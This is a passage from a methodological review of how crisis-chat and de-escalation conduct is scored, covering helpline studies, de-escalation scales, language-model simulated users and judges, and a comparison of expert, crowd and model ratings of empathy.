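Cote and Mishara, in *Effect of helping suicidal people using text messaging*, analysed 112 transcripts from a Canadian text helpline, along with counsellors' assessments and questionnaires that users had completed beforehand. Counsellors nearly always explored possible solutions but seldom did a complete risk assessment or developed a workable plan. Reinforcing a strength or positive action, which resembles Affirm in the MITI, was the only technique that significantly predicted positive effects. One significant result among many tests is weak evidence, because at the usual 5% threshold about one in 20 useless techniques will look useful by chance.

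The risk of false findings grows as researchers measure more features. A preprint from Singapore, *What makes text-based online chat work*, examined 26 features of helpers' messages in 1,062 youth chats, including response times and emoticons, to see which went with users finding the service useful. Even if none of the 26 was related to usefulness, the 5% threshold would produce 1.3 false findings on average.

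Schwab-Reese, Short and colleagues (2024), in *Rapport Building in Written Crisis Services*, worked with a much more detailed scheme. They took 314 of the 1,153 text and chat conversations that a US child abuse hotline handled in July 2020 and applied 127 codes a total of 22,326 times. These are the seven that concern rapport, with invented examples:

| Code | Example | Conversations containing it |
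|---|---|---|
| Validation | "Anyone would be fed up by now." | 226 (72%) |
| Apology | "I'm so sorry this is happening." | 213 (68%) |
| Paraphrasing | "So you asked and got no answer." | 170 (54%) |
| Praise | "I'm glad you wrote to us today." | 145 (46%) |
| Interpretation | "It sounds as if you feel you don't matter to them." | 125 (40%) |
| Open question | "What has this week been like?" | 124 (39%) |
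| Unconditional positive regard | "You deserve to be listened to." | 66 (21%) |

The team reached 95% agreement after a second practice round of 30 conversations. Many of the 127 codes presumably don't apply to most messages, so this percentage is weak evidence that coders agreed on any particular code.

The researchers measured outcomes with a survey after the conversation. They counted 45 conversations as successful because the user gave the most favourable answer to all five questions, which covered hope, information, preparedness, stress and whether chat or text was a good way to get help. Only four users gave the least favourable answer to all five, so the comparison group also included users whose answers were mostly negative.

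To the researchers' surprise, counsellors in the less successful conversations made more rapport-building statements, although the conversations were about equally long. Counsellors in the successful conversations tended to refer to the user's situation without repeating the user's words, while those in the less successful ones were often vague ("I'm sorry to hear that") or just repeated what the user had written. Both kinds of statement would still count as rapport-building in a behaviour count. Reply A's apology is similarly vague. Reply B is more specific, although it stays rather close to the user's wording.

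The groups were too small for formal statistics, and the researchers knew which conversations had gone well when they compared the groups. Their finding about specific replies is therefore a good hypothesis to test on new conversations. It offers one explanation for the Danish result, in which expressing empathy went with a better impact. A particular quality of empathic statement may be what helps.

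The label also matters for praise. Schwab-Reese and colleagues warn that praise may lead young people to give the answers they think the counsellor wants, but the Canadian study found a benefit from reinforcing strengths. "You kept asking when nobody answered" and "Good job!" are both praise, but a MITI coder would mark only the first as an affirmation.

### What psychotherapy research adds

There is far more data on empathy in therapy than in crisis chats. *Therapist Empathy and Client Outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) combined results from 82 samples totaling 6,138 clients and found an average correlation of 0.28 between the therapist's empathy and the client's outcome. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 59% of clients whose therapist is above the median for empathy would have an above-median outcome, compared with 41% of the others, a modest but useful difference.

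In an earlier version of the analysis, from 2011, the correlation was 0.32 when clients rated empathy and 0.25 when observers did, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Coding schemes are closer to observers' ratings, so 0.25 is the fairer comparison. The correlation may be even lower for crisis chats, because the therapists in the analysis mostly saw clients over several sessions and the observers could usually hear the sessions.

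Client ratings have the advantage that clients know whether they felt understood. But clients often rate the outcome as well, and their mood may affect both ratings. Someone who leaves a conversation angry, for example, may give low marks to both the counsellor and their own progress. The two ratings would then correlate even if the counsellor's conduct had no effect on the outcome.

Crisis Text Line's *Spotlight on Genuine Concern in Text-based Crisis Conversations* reports that texters who felt their counsellor was genuinely concerned were 10 times as likely to find the conversation helpful and five times as likely to say they were less suicidal. The same texters rated both the concern and the outcomes, which weakens this evidence. "Times as likely" can also exaggerate a difference if it refers to odds. A rise from 50% to 91% multiplies the odds by about 10 but less than doubles the share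 of people who were helped.

Gould and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline*, interviewed 437 suicidal people who had called one of 12 crisis centres. Nearly 98% said the call had helped, and 88.1% said it had stopped them from killing themselves. The researchers then compared callers' impressions of the counsellor with these outcomes. Only about 10 callers can have said that the call didn't help, which leaves few unhelpful calls to compare with the helpful ones, so the interviews offer limited evidence about which behaviours made the service work.

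### Easy and difficult conversations

Coded skill can be correlated with better outcomes even if skill has no effect, because some visitors are easier to help than others. A visitor who explains the problem clearly and answers questions gives the counsellor more to reflect back than one who types "idk" to everything, and may also be more likely to feel better whatever the counsellor does.

Suppose researchers code 100 chats, half of them easy and half difficult. Counsellors get a high score in 40 of the 50 easy chats but only 10 of the 50 difficult ones. Visitors improve in 80% of easy chats and 30% of difficult ones, regardless of the counsellor's score.

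| | Improved after high-scoring replies | Improved after low-scoring replies |
|---|---|---|
| Easy chats | 32 of 40 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Difficult chats | 3 of 10 (30%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| All chats | 35 of 50 (70%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |

In this example, high-scoring replies made no difference to the chance of improvement, although they appear to make it much more likely if you look only at the bottom row.

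The same mechanism can make a helpful behaviour look harmful. If counsellors express more sympathy when someone is in a terrible state, the columns swap and sympathy appears to cut the improvement rate from 70% to 40%. This could explain why the less successful conversations on the child abuse hotline contained more rapport-building, and why warmth went with slightly worse symptoms in the peer-support study by Yang and colleagues. The mechanism could equally be hiding a benefit in either study.

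There is direct evidence that a caller's level of risk affects how the call ends. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, describes a study by Britton and colleagues of 646 calls to a US crisis line for veterans. Of the calls from people at higher risk, 77% ended in a referral, compared with 49% of calls from people at lower risk. Overall, 84% of calls ended in either resolution or referral, both of which Britton and colleagues counted as favourable. Cox and colleagues took their categories of resolved and unresolved from the same study. A service that judged its counsellors by how many calls they resolved without a referral could penalise those who took the most serious calls.

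Researchers can address this by measuring how distressed people are at the start and comparing conversations with similar starting distress. The Lifeline's pre-chat survey is useful for this because the counsellor hasn't yet influenced the answers. Adjusting for how negative the visitor's messages are during the chat is riskier, because a good counsellor may make them less negative, and the adjustment would then remove part of the benefit the researchers want to find. Even a good survey misses things that make someone hard to help, such as a parent in the next room or a bad experience with the last counsellor.

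Researchers could also compare counsellors. If the queue sends each visitor to whoever is free, counsellors on the same shift should receive similar visitors on average. Researchers could then test whether visitors do better with counsellors who usually score well on *other* chats. Cox and colleagues recommend studying differences between counsellors, which they couldn't do themselves because they analysed each chat separately.

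### Missing answers and selected chats

Surveys at the end of a chat miss the people who close the window without answering. In the Danish study, only 102 of the 444 sessions about suicide (23%) had ratings. If 35.9% of those children felt better, the share across all 444 sessions could be anywhere from 8% to 85%, depending on how the others felt. Neither extreme is likely, but the range can't be narrowed using the survey alone.

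Missing answers can also distort the link between a behaviour and the outcome. If users whom a counsellor has offended tend to leave without answering, the survey will miss many of the chats in which a bad reply did harm. If grateful users tend to answer after warm chats but not after cool ones, warmth will look more useful than it is. Researchers can't tell from the completed surveys which of these has happened, but they could code a sample of chats from people who didn't answer to see whether those chats differ. Schwab-Reese and colleagues included some conversations without surveys for this reason.

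In that study, 263 of the 314 users (84%) answered at least one question after the conversation. The researchers picked conversations partly by their survey answers, to get a wide range of experiences, so the 84% can't be taken as the response rate for all the hotline's users. This is a sensible way to discover what counsellors do, but it makes the sample unsuitable for estimating how often anything happens.

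Cox and colleagues' sample was selective in other ways. They included only first-time users who said they were suicidal and whose chats lasted at least 30 minutes, so the study missed anyone who left after five minutes because the first few replies irritated them. They also left out chats with an unclear outcome. This made the comparison closer to one between two extremes, which tend to differ more than ordinary conversations do.

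It's also hard to combine the results of these studies because they measure different things. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a scoping review, found that outcome assessments varied considerably even among studies of telephone lines. In the chat and text studies described here, a better outcome could mean a calmer tone at the end, a child's own rating or five very positive survey answers.

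### Training counsellors to behave differently

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by changing what counsellors do and seeing whether visitors benefit. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved*, a non-randomised trial, tested training in motivational interviewing. All 53 counsellors in the analysis had chats using both the usual approach and motivational interviewing, so differences between counsellors are less likely to explain the result than if the trial had compared two separate groups. Chats lasted about 55 minutes on average in both conditions.

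Visitors' scores on every measured suicide risk factor improved between the start and end of the chat, about as much with the usual approach as with motivational interviewing. The counsellors had more experience by the time of the motivational interviewing chats (an average of 349 days at the helpline, compared with 263), but accounting for experience didn't improve the statistical models.

This result is disappointing for anyone who hopes that teaching counsellors to score better on a scheme like the MITI will help their visitors, but it isn't conclusive. Training may not change what counsellors write very much, particularly if they already listen well, and an hour's chat may be too short for the change to show. To find out whether the method doesn't work or counsellors barely used it, researchers need to code chats from before and after the training and measure how much the counsellors'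 replies changed.

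## Can de-escalation be rated from text?

Most of the schemes described so far are for conversations with people who want to change something or need comfort. De-escalation scales are for encounters with someone who is angry and may become violent, usually in a hospital, where both people can see and hear each other. In 2009 Nau and colleagues published the De-escalating Aggressive Behaviour Scale (DABS) in German. It lists seven things that staff should do, and an observer scores each from 1 to 5. *Effective ingredients of verbal de‐escalation* describes the DABS as the only previous attempt to quantify de-escalation skill. The English version, the EMDABS, keeps the seven items and adds descriptions of good and bad practice for each.

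### The items and what text leaves out

In *The Italian implemented de-escalating aggressive behavior scale (IIDABS)*, Corsi, Accardo and colleagues (2025) translated the English scale and its anchors and added an eighth item on non-verbal language. The table gives their summary of the anchors, and the last column is a judgement of how much a rater could tell from a transcript.

| Item | Score of 1 | Score of 3 | Score of 5 | Readable from text? |
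|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validate the person's reasons | Dismissive | Not given | Genuinely empathetic and validating | Yes |
| Reduce fear | No empathy | Not given | Proactive and hopeful | Partly |
| Ask about doubts and causes of anxiety | Dismissive | Not given | Genuinely empathetic and validating | Yes |
| Provide guidance | Dismissive | Generic or unhelpful | Comprehensive and helpful | Yes |
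| Develop possible agreements | Avoids responsibility | Partly engages | Commits fully to a resolution | Yes |
| Stay calm | Loses control | Partly manages emotions | Calming presence | Partly |
| Act prudently to protect oneself | Creates risk | Overly cautious | Acts prudently | No |
| Body language (Italian version only) | Defensive or aggressive | Forced or unnatural | Open, relaxed, spontaneous | No |

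Two of the anchors are odd. The item on asking questions has the same description as the item on validation, so a rater who relied on this summary could give full marks to someone who asked no questions. The prudence item puts two opposite faults on the same scale, with too little caution at 1 and too much at 3.

*A Multidisciplinary Occupational Medicine-Based Intervention Protocol for Conflict Prevention and Crisis Management* (Corsi, Stefanini and colleagues, 2025) describes good practice for each item in plainer terms, which helps with the doubtful cases. For the question item, staff should try to understand the person's concerns and the root of the problem. For calm, they should keep a steady voice and pace. For prudence, they should stand at a moderate distance without looking guarded or afraid.

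The prudence item does not apply to chats, where there is no physical distance to keep. It also concerns the helper's physical safety, whereas the person at risk in a chat is usually the user.

Raters can only partly judge a helper's calm from text. Typing in capitals or returning an insult shows that a helper has lost control, but a helper who writes a neutral sentence could be calm or furious. *Verbal de-escalation techniques for the prevention and management of workplace violence*, a systematic review, lists tone and pace of speech among the main techniques, and a transcript contains neither. The closest equivalents to pace in a chat are the speed and length of replies, but nobody knows whether a fast reply soothes an angry person or makes them feel dismissed.

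The first technique in that review, setting limits on unacceptable behaviour, has no item of its own in the DABS. It would be easy to code in a transcript, as in "I want to sort this out, but I'll have to end the chat if you threaten me." A text version of the scale could therefore add an item for it as well as dropping some others.

### How the scale performs on video

To write the English anchors, the developers reviewed 50 real conflicts between staff and patients and compared them with 19 publications. The anchors therefore describe what staff did and what other writers recommend. Hallett and Dickens found five theories of de-escalation in the literature, none with empirical support, so the developers had little stronger evidence to use.

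Three raters then used the EMDABS to score 272 simulations based on those conflicts. The ICC was 0.752, just inside the range usually called excellent. This ICC measures the reliability of a single rater's scores, but it ignores consistent differences in how strict the raters were.

The developers also report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.901. This statistic measures how closely scores on different items rise and fall together, and a high value suggests that the items measure the same thing. But this figure may instead measure the consistency of the raters. The standard formula for the reliability of three raters' average score gives 3 × 0.752 / (1 + 2 × 0.752), which is also 0.901, and software reports this number as Cronbach's alpha if someone enters the raters in place of the items. The match could be a coincidence, but if it isn't, the alpha repeats the evidence about the raters and adds none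 about the items.

A factor analysis, which estimates the smallest number of underlying qualities that could explain the scores, found that one was enough. This supports reporting a single average, as researchers plan to do in *Simulation-Based Education for Staff Managing Aggression and Externalizing Behaviors in Children*, the protocol for a study in which two clinicians will rate hospital staff from video. But an average can hide a serious fault. A staff member who scores 5 on six items and 1 on staying calm averages 4.4, even though the patient may remember only the moment when the staff member lost their temper.

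The Italian study gives agreement for each item. Three raters scored 73 employees of a university veterinary department in role-plays before and after a course on handling conflict:

| Item | ICC |
|---|---|
| Non-verbal language | 0.733 |
| Developing solutions | 0.708 |
| Providing explanations | 0.706 |
| Reducing emotion | 0.694 |
| Inquiring about motivations | 0.687 |
| Reducing risks | 0.667 |
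| Validation | 0.660 |
| Managing one's own emotions | 0.615 |

This agreement is good on the scale used elsewhere in this field, though Corsi and colleagues call it excellent. It is still impressive for trainee doctors who had half an hour of instruction and three practice videos. The raters agreed most on body language, which transcripts don't record.

The alpha in this study was 0.957, which for eight items implies an average correlation between items of about 0.74. That is slightly higher than the agreement between raters on any single item. The comparison is rough, because the calculation may have used scores averaged over the three raters, but one would expect this pattern if each rater formed a general impression of a person and marked every item to match.

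If all the items rise and fall together because raters score them from a general impression, dropping two or three for use with text might barely change how the scale ranks helpers. But the raters could see and hear the helper when they scored validation and guidance, and their impression may have come largely from voice and posture. Agreement could fall when raters have only a transcript, even on the items that seem ratable from text.

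### Training studies and the missing text version

Training raises scores on the scale. In *Student nurses' de-escalation of patient aggression* (2010), experts used the DABS to rate 156 videos of 78 German nursing students, without knowing which were recorded before training and which after. The average score rose from 2.74 to 3.65. *Effects of de-escalation training on student nurses' skills and confidence* (Nag, Gjestad and Senneseth, 2023) included a control group and found that students who had 50 minutes of training scored 0.8 standard deviations higher than those still waiting for it. The control group had only ten students, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

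The Italian employees improved too, but that study is weaker evidence, partly because it had no control group. The validation paper describes the raters as blinded, but according to the protocol they watched the role-plays live from a discreet position, so they presumably knew whether the training had taken place. The protocol also says that the median rose on every item, but the published table shows it unchanged at 3 for developing solutions.

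As Nag and colleagues note, the EMDABS does not measure the outcome, and the patients in these studies were actors or other simulated patients.

A search found no version of the DABS validated on transcripts or chat. The IAHSS Foundation, which supports research on hospital security, considers the need to observe staff directly a drawback of the scale even in hospitals. An inexpensive test would be to transcribe some of the existing simulations, have new raters score the transcripts, and compare their scores with those from the videos. If staff ranked similarly on both, that would support using the items that can be rated from text on conversations held in writing.

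### Scoring the two replies

Here is one plausible set of scores for the invented replies to the user who has stopped taking their tablets, using the four readable items and the fear item:

| Item | Reply A | Reply B | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validate reasons | 3 | 4 | A names a likely feeling, B the actual complaint |
| Reduce fear | 3 | 3 | Both are attentive, neither offers any hope |
| Ask about doubts | 1 | 4 | Only B asks anything |
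| Provide guidance | 3 | 2 | A's advice is generic, B gives none |
| Develop agreements | 1 | 2 | A leaves the user to act alone, B has at least begun to engage |
| Average | 2.2 | 3.0 | |

Reply B scores higher than Reply A on the DABS, as it did on the MITI, but on the DABS Reply A's instruction earns some credit as guidance instead of counting against the helper. Reply A's DABS score would be higher if it had included useful detail about how to reach the doctor today.

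Reply B's low scores for guidance and agreement also reflect how short it is. Staff in a role-play have several minutes (four on average in the Norwegian videos) to listen first and propose something later. Scoring a single message on all the items would push writers to validate, ask questions, advise and agree a plan in one paragraph, which may be a poor way to talk to someone who is angry.

Like the MITI, the DABS and its translations have no item for suicide risk, so a reply with no question about suicide risk could still get a perfect score.

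### Codes for written disputes

Two schemes rate conflict that took place in writing, so no tone of voice is lost through transcription. Both have been applied to Wikipedia talk pages, where editors argue about what an article should say.

In *How to Disagree Well* (2022), De Kock, Stafford and Vlachos coded 3,865 utterances from 213 disputes. Their codes for rebuttals range from personal attacks at the bottom to refutations of the central argument at the top. Separate codes cover moves that help to settle a dispute, such as asking a question or clarifying a point. An utterance can have several codes, so a comment that insults an editor and then answers their argument gets both codes.

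The ladder measures how well people argue rather than how well they calm others. Refuting the main point is the best rebuttal a Wikipedia editor can make, but a MITI coder could mark the same sentence as Confront, and someone shouting at a receptionist is unlikely to welcome it. The codes for questions and clarification would transfer more easily to a support chat. The labels also helped a model predict which disputes would escalate.

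Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020) measure something closer to de-escalation in *Conversational Receptiveness*. They define receptiveness as using language that shows a willingness to engage thoughtfully with opposing views. Their program gives higher scores for acknowledging the other person's view and for hedging ("perhaps", "it may be that"). It tends to give lower scores for negations and for explanatory words such as "because" and "therefore". Explanatory words may lower the score because they can sound like lecturing.

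A program does the counting, so the same text always gets the same score, and what needs checking is whether the score matches what readers perceive. In discussions between government executives who disagreed about policy, each executive's score matched their partner's view of how receptive they had been, but not their own view. This is a reason to be cautious about asking helpers to rate themselves.

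Wikipedia editors who wrote more receptively at the start of a conversation were less likely to receive a personal attack later. This links conduct to a result in real written conversations, but the study can't fully separate the effect of the wording from that of the situation, because editors may write more receptively when the topic is mild or the other person seems reasonable. A program that counts phrases can also give unhelpful replies high scores. "I understand that you feel ignored, and perhaps we could look at this together" would score well even as the fourth consecutive reply to someone who still hasn't been helped.

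### Police encounters with a simulated civilian

Police trainers have their own observer scale, the De-escalating Persons in Crisis Competencies Tool, on which a rater scores 14 skills from 0 (absent) to 3 (proficient). Like the EMDABS, it rates the trainee's conduct. People who had experienced mental illness helped design it. *Psychophysiological insights and user perspectives*, a study of virtual-reality training, used the tool. Its Cronbach's alpha is 0.89, which measures consistency among the items, not agreement between raters.

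*DeEscalWild* (Hasan, Charu and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of transcripts for building training simulations. The researchers gathered about 5,000 videos of police from 23 sources on YouTube, TikTok and Facebook. A language model checked each transcript for 30 features, such as whether police were present and whether tension rose, and the researchers kept 1,500 encounters. These average 18 minutes and about 190 turns. The researchers used 1,350 to develop models and held back 150 for testing.

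In the test, the language model plays the civilian. It receives a description of the situation and of the civilian's state of mind, motives and initial tension. At each turn, it reads what the real officer said and writes the civilian's answer. Language-model judging produces two scores, each from 0 to 100. The first is for how realistic the answers are. The second is for the final outcome of the encounter, using four bands with penalties.

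The outcome score helps to assess whether a model is a credible practice partner for officers, not whether it is good at de-escalation. The model plays the civilian, and the officer's lines come from the recording and stay the same whatever the model writes. A simulated civilian who gives in at once would produce a peaceful ending and a high score but be useless for training. Hasan and colleagues explicitly want the civilians to escalate when a real person would. The best score is therefore the one closest to the score of the original encounter.

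Hasan and colleagues report that small models did better on every measure, including ratings by people, after further training on the transcripts. The best known of these, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, also beat Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four of the measures compare the model's answer with what the real civilian said, so they favour a model that has learned how people talk in such videos, although a different answer might be just as believable.

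The human checks on the data gave good results, but they cover only the choice of videos and the transcription. They don't establish that a judge's outcome score matches a person's. Two people reviewed 100 videos and agreed on 90.9% of the decisions about which to keep. Fewer than 1% of the words in the transcripts were wrong, but the error rate for identifying the speaker was between 6% and 8%. Speaker errors matter more for de-escalation, because a threat means something different if it came from the officer.

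Transcripts also leave out much of what decides a police encounter. If a man stops shouting halfway through, the officer may have calmed him or may have handcuffed him, and a rater can tell which only if someone mentions it.

### Scoring the change in a simulated user

Sun, Xu and Li (2026), in *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints*, tested models as the helper. Nonviolent Communication, developed by Marshall Rosenberg, teaches people to describe what happened without judging it, recognise the feelings and needs involved, and make requests that the other person can refuse. Sun and colleagues used these ideas to instruct a language model to avoid guessing at people's motives, acknowledge feelings without endorsing blame, offer options instead of orders, and ask for missing details before giving advice. Reply A breaks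 the last two of these rules, and Reply B follows them.

They compared three models with and without the instructions. Each talked for five turns with a simulated user who began with a complaint about, for example, a colleague or a partner. Three other set-ups played the user, and the researchers ran 500 conversations for each combination. A language-model judge then read the whole conversation and scored how the user's level of conflict had changed:

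| Score | What the judge looks for in the user |
|---|---|
| −2 | New hostility, or refusal to communicate |
| −1 | More defensiveness or frustration |
| 0 | The same grievances repeated, with no resolution |
| +1 | Acknowledgement of another perspective |
| +2 | Joint problem-solving, or control of their emotions |

These are the average scores from one judge, DeepSeek-V3, first with an ordinary prompt and then with the Nonviolent Communication instructions:

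| Model in the helper's role | User played by Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion parameters) | User played by Qwen3 (4 billion) | User played by Llama 3.1 (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 1.02 → 1.11 | 0.50 → 0.66 | −0.53 → −0.35 |
| Qwen3-VL (8 billion) | 1.05 → 1.23 | 0.20 → 0.39 | −0.69 → −0.48 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 1.19 → 1.35 | 0.75 → 0.86 | −1.15 → −0.93 |

The instructions raised the average in all nine cases, by 0.08 to 0.22 points. This consistency is the study's best evidence, because some of the individual differences are tiny. With Mistral and the middle user, for instance, the share of conversations that escalated fell only from 18.4% to 17.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the most difficult user, escalation fell by 7 or 8 percentage points for every model, but more than half of the conversations still got worse.

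Sun and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a second judge. They did not have people rate the conversations, and they acknowledge that language models generated both the users' behaviour and the scores. A judge model might give high scores to phrases that sound like de-escalation, and a simulated user might respond to them more readily than a person would. This concern applies to the study's main example, in which a model that opened with practical solutions scored −1 and one that opened with "I hear how frustrated you are" scored +2. A real customer who has heard that sentence from several call centres may react differently.

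The score also treats persistence as failure. A user who keeps repeating a justified complaint gets 0, while one who drops the complaint and becomes cooperative gets +2. But someone whose employer hasn't paid them has good reason to stay annoyed until they're paid.

### When the score depends on the other person

The table of results is a good test of scoring by result because the same helpers met different users. A helper's average was 1.5 to 2.3 points lower with the hardest user than with the easiest. The instructions the study was testing changed the average by about a tenth as much. The same model averaged −0.35 with better instructions and a harder user, and 1.02 with worse instructions and an easier user, so anyone who saw only the averages would prefer the helper with the worse instructions.

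Sun and colleagues observed that user models with more parameters seemed more attached to their initial conflict, so they labelled the three users low, medium and high in resistance. Size may not be the reason, because the three models also come from different families and generations, and no comparison varied size alone. Small models may just be worse at staying in character as an angry person and drift back to the polite style they learned in training. In that case, a high score would partly measure how badly the simulation worked.

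Giving every helper the same simulated user makes the comparison fair, but the result may not hold for other users. Under both prompts, Mistral scored highest of the three models with the two easier users and lowest with the hardest, so which model scores best depends on the simulated user.

Which model averages higher depends on the mix of users. With the ordinary prompt, if 90% of users resembled the easiest and 10% the hardest, Mistral would average 0.96 and Llama 0.87. With half of each, Llama would average 0.25 and Mistral 0.02. A service would need to know how many of its users are hard to calm before choosing between the models, so an average over an arbitrary set of simulated users isn't enough.

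Llama may have led with the hardest user because the same Llama model was playing the user, and a model may respond unusually well to wording from another copy of itself. The study can't separate this effect from real skill, but a test with users played by several unrelated models could.

Ratings of conduct also depend on the other person, though apparently less. In the German study, untrained students averaged 2.50 in one scenario and 3.01 in the other, a gap more than half the size of the overall gain from training. Each student did one scenario before training and the other afterwards, and the order varied between students, so the difference between scenarios could not explain the whole improvement.

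Result scores for real people are also hard to assign from text, because the signs of aggression are often physical. In *Differentiating Therapeutic Responses That Reduce Restrictive Practice Use and Situational Aggression*, nurses on an acute mental health unit recorded the level of aggression before and after they tried to calm someone. Their six-point scale runs from calm (level 1) through agitation, such as pacing or shaking (level 2), and verbal aggression (level 3) to higher levels that include attacks on property and physical violence. A chat transcript shows level 3 fairly well, but it can't distinguish a calm user from one who is pacing between messages, or show that a user has just thrown something at a wall.

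Crisis services have an incentive to score results automatically because they handle so many conversations. Tripodi, Buda and colleagues argue in *Assessing effective de-escalation of crisis conversations using transformer-based models and trend statistics* that measuring de-escalation across millions of text conversations requires models that track gradual changes in how positive or negative a person's emotions are. A graded score improves on a simple positive or negative label. But anger and sadness are both negative, so a user who stops raging and starts to cry might show no change on such a measure, although most counsellors would say the conversation had progressed.

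Even a correct rating of the ending doesn't show how the helper achieved it. Hallett and Dickens include improving the relationship and minimising coercion in their definition of de-escalation, but a helper can also get a peaceful ending by agreeing with everything an angry person says, promising something that won't happen or threatening to call the police. All of these would score well if raters judged only the result. Raters who judge the helper's conduct should catch them, provided they know which promises the helper can keep.

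The alternative is to record conduct and result separately and test how they are related. Cibelli, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the role of staff and team communication in reducing seclusion, restraint*, plan to do this with footage from body-worn cameras on mental health wards in England. They will analyse what staff say and do in 64 real incidents and test which kinds of communication are associated with success. They chose that number to detect a doubling of the success rate, so they could easily miss a smaller benefit. Because staff decide when to switch the cameras on, the footage may also omit whatever set off the incident, whereas a chat log starts with the first message.

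## How far do experts, lay raters and language models agree?

Hasan and colleagues and Sun and colleagues used language models to score de-escalation, but neither study established that people would have given the same scores. Kumar and colleagues compared human and model ratings of empathy by having three experts, paid online workers and three language models rate the same 200 text conversations. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2026, but the figures below come from the 2025 preprint.

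### Four frameworks and 21 questions

The researchers took 50 conversations from each of four collections, each with its own framework:

| Framework | Conversations | Questions | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | Short chats between paid workers, one of whom describes a situation that fits a set emotion | 3: empathy, relevance, fluency | 1 to 5 |
| EPITOME | A Reddit post and one response | 3: emotional reactions, explorations, interpretations | 0 to 2 |
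| Perceived Empathy | A personal story and one written reply | 9: how far the reply would make the person feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen, plus emotional support, practical advice and effort | 1 to 7 |
| Lend an Ear | Four-minute chats about a problem at work | 6, listed below | 1 to 5 |

The abstract uses "real-world" loosely to describe these conversations. Workers wrote the Empathetic Dialogues conversations for the dataset, and a language model played the troubled partner in Lend an Ear.

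Kumar and colleagues introduced Lend an Ear themselves, drawing on motivational interviewing and research on listening. Three of its items reward good conduct and three record faults. Here are plausible scores for the two invented replies to the user who has stopped taking their tablets:

| Item | How far did the supporter... | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validating Emotions | validate the partner's emotions? | 3 | 3 |
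| Encouraging Elaboration | ask questions and encourage the partner to say more? | 1 | 4 |
| Demonstrating Understanding | paraphrase to show understanding? | 2 | 5 |
| Advice Giving | give unsolicited advice? | 5 | 1 |
| Self-Oriented | shift the focus to themselves? | 1 | 1 |
| Dismissing Emotions | dismiss the partner's emotions? | 2 | 1 |

Reply B does much better, as it did under the MITI. Unlike EPITOME, Lend an Ear counts Reply A's instruction against it. It also gives some credit for sympathy, which the MITI does not. Like the MITI and the DABS, Lend an Ear has no item for suicide risk.

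The three experts co-wrote the study. Two are senior professors of communication, and the third is a junior researcher who trained with one of them. They read a brief overview of each framework and then rated all 200 conversations separately. Coders in this field normally practise together until they agree, so Kumar and colleagues regard the experts' agreement as a minimum that proper training would raise. They cite research on Verbal Person Centeredness in which trained coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73 on 15-minute conversations.

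The researchers reused the crowd ratings that came with the three older collections and recruited 150 crowd workers to rate Lend an Ear. They averaged the workers' ratings of each conversation, except in EPITOME, which had only one rater per response. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all since surpassed by newer ones. The three models gave similar ratings, so most of the results are for Gemini. The prompt included a long guide to empathic communication and three examples with experts' scores, which is more help than most of the crowd had.

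### Where the experts agreed

The table gives weighted kappas for 12 of the 21 questions. The experts' figure is the median kappa across the three pairs of experts. The other columns compare Gemini's and the crowd's ratings with the median of the three experts' ratings.

| Question | Experts with each other | Gemini with experts | Crowd with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical Advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
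| Explorations (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Self-Oriented (Lend an Ear) | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Encouraging Elaboration (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Advice Giving (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Validated (Perceived Empathy) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Emotional Reactions (EPITOME) | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Empathy (Empathetic Dialogues) | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Dismissing Emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
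| Demonstrating Understanding (Lend an Ear) | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Validating Emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Interpretations (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Median for all 21 questions | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

With 50 conversations per question, a kappa can easily be off by 0.1 or 0.2, so small differences in the table mean little.

The experts agreed most about conduct that is easy to point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice. They agreed much less about whether a supporter had shown understanding, which most definitions of empathy treat as central. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to vague definitions and the need to guess at people's intentions. The results for Interpretations are consistent with vague definitions. Two experts agreed fairly well with each other (0.62), but neither agreed much with the third (0.26 and 0.29). This suggests the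 third expert read the question differently, which training could fix.

For now, a rubric of only the most reliable items would give supporters credit for asking questions but would not measure whether they understood the answers.

### How close the models came

Gemini's median kappa of 0.60 isn't directly comparable with the experts' 0.58. The experts' kappa compares one person with another, while Gemini's compares the model with the median of three people, which contains less random error. A fourth expert who agreed with each of the others at 0.58 would score roughly 0.67 against their average. *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026), Northwestern University's press article about the study, calls the models "almost as good" as experts at identifying empathy, which seems about right.

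Gemini also tended to do better on the questions where the experts agreed more with each other. Across the 21 questions, the experts' kappas correlated at 0.67 with Gemini's and at 0.17 with the crowd's. Expert agreement is therefore a useful but imperfect guide to which items a model can score.

The clearest exception is Dismissing Emotions. The experts' median kappa was 0.49, but Gemini's kappa with them was only 0.17. In separate tests reported in the preprint's supplement, none of the three models got above 0.14 on this item with either of two kinds of prompt. If dismissive replies were rare in the sample, any kappa for them would be unstable, but the experts rated the same conversations and agreed with each other much more. This failure matters because a service that screens conversations for harmful replies needs to catch dismissive ones.

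### Items that overlap

Raters can agree on several items that all measure the same thing. Kumar and colleagues checked for this with the variance inflation factor, or VIF:

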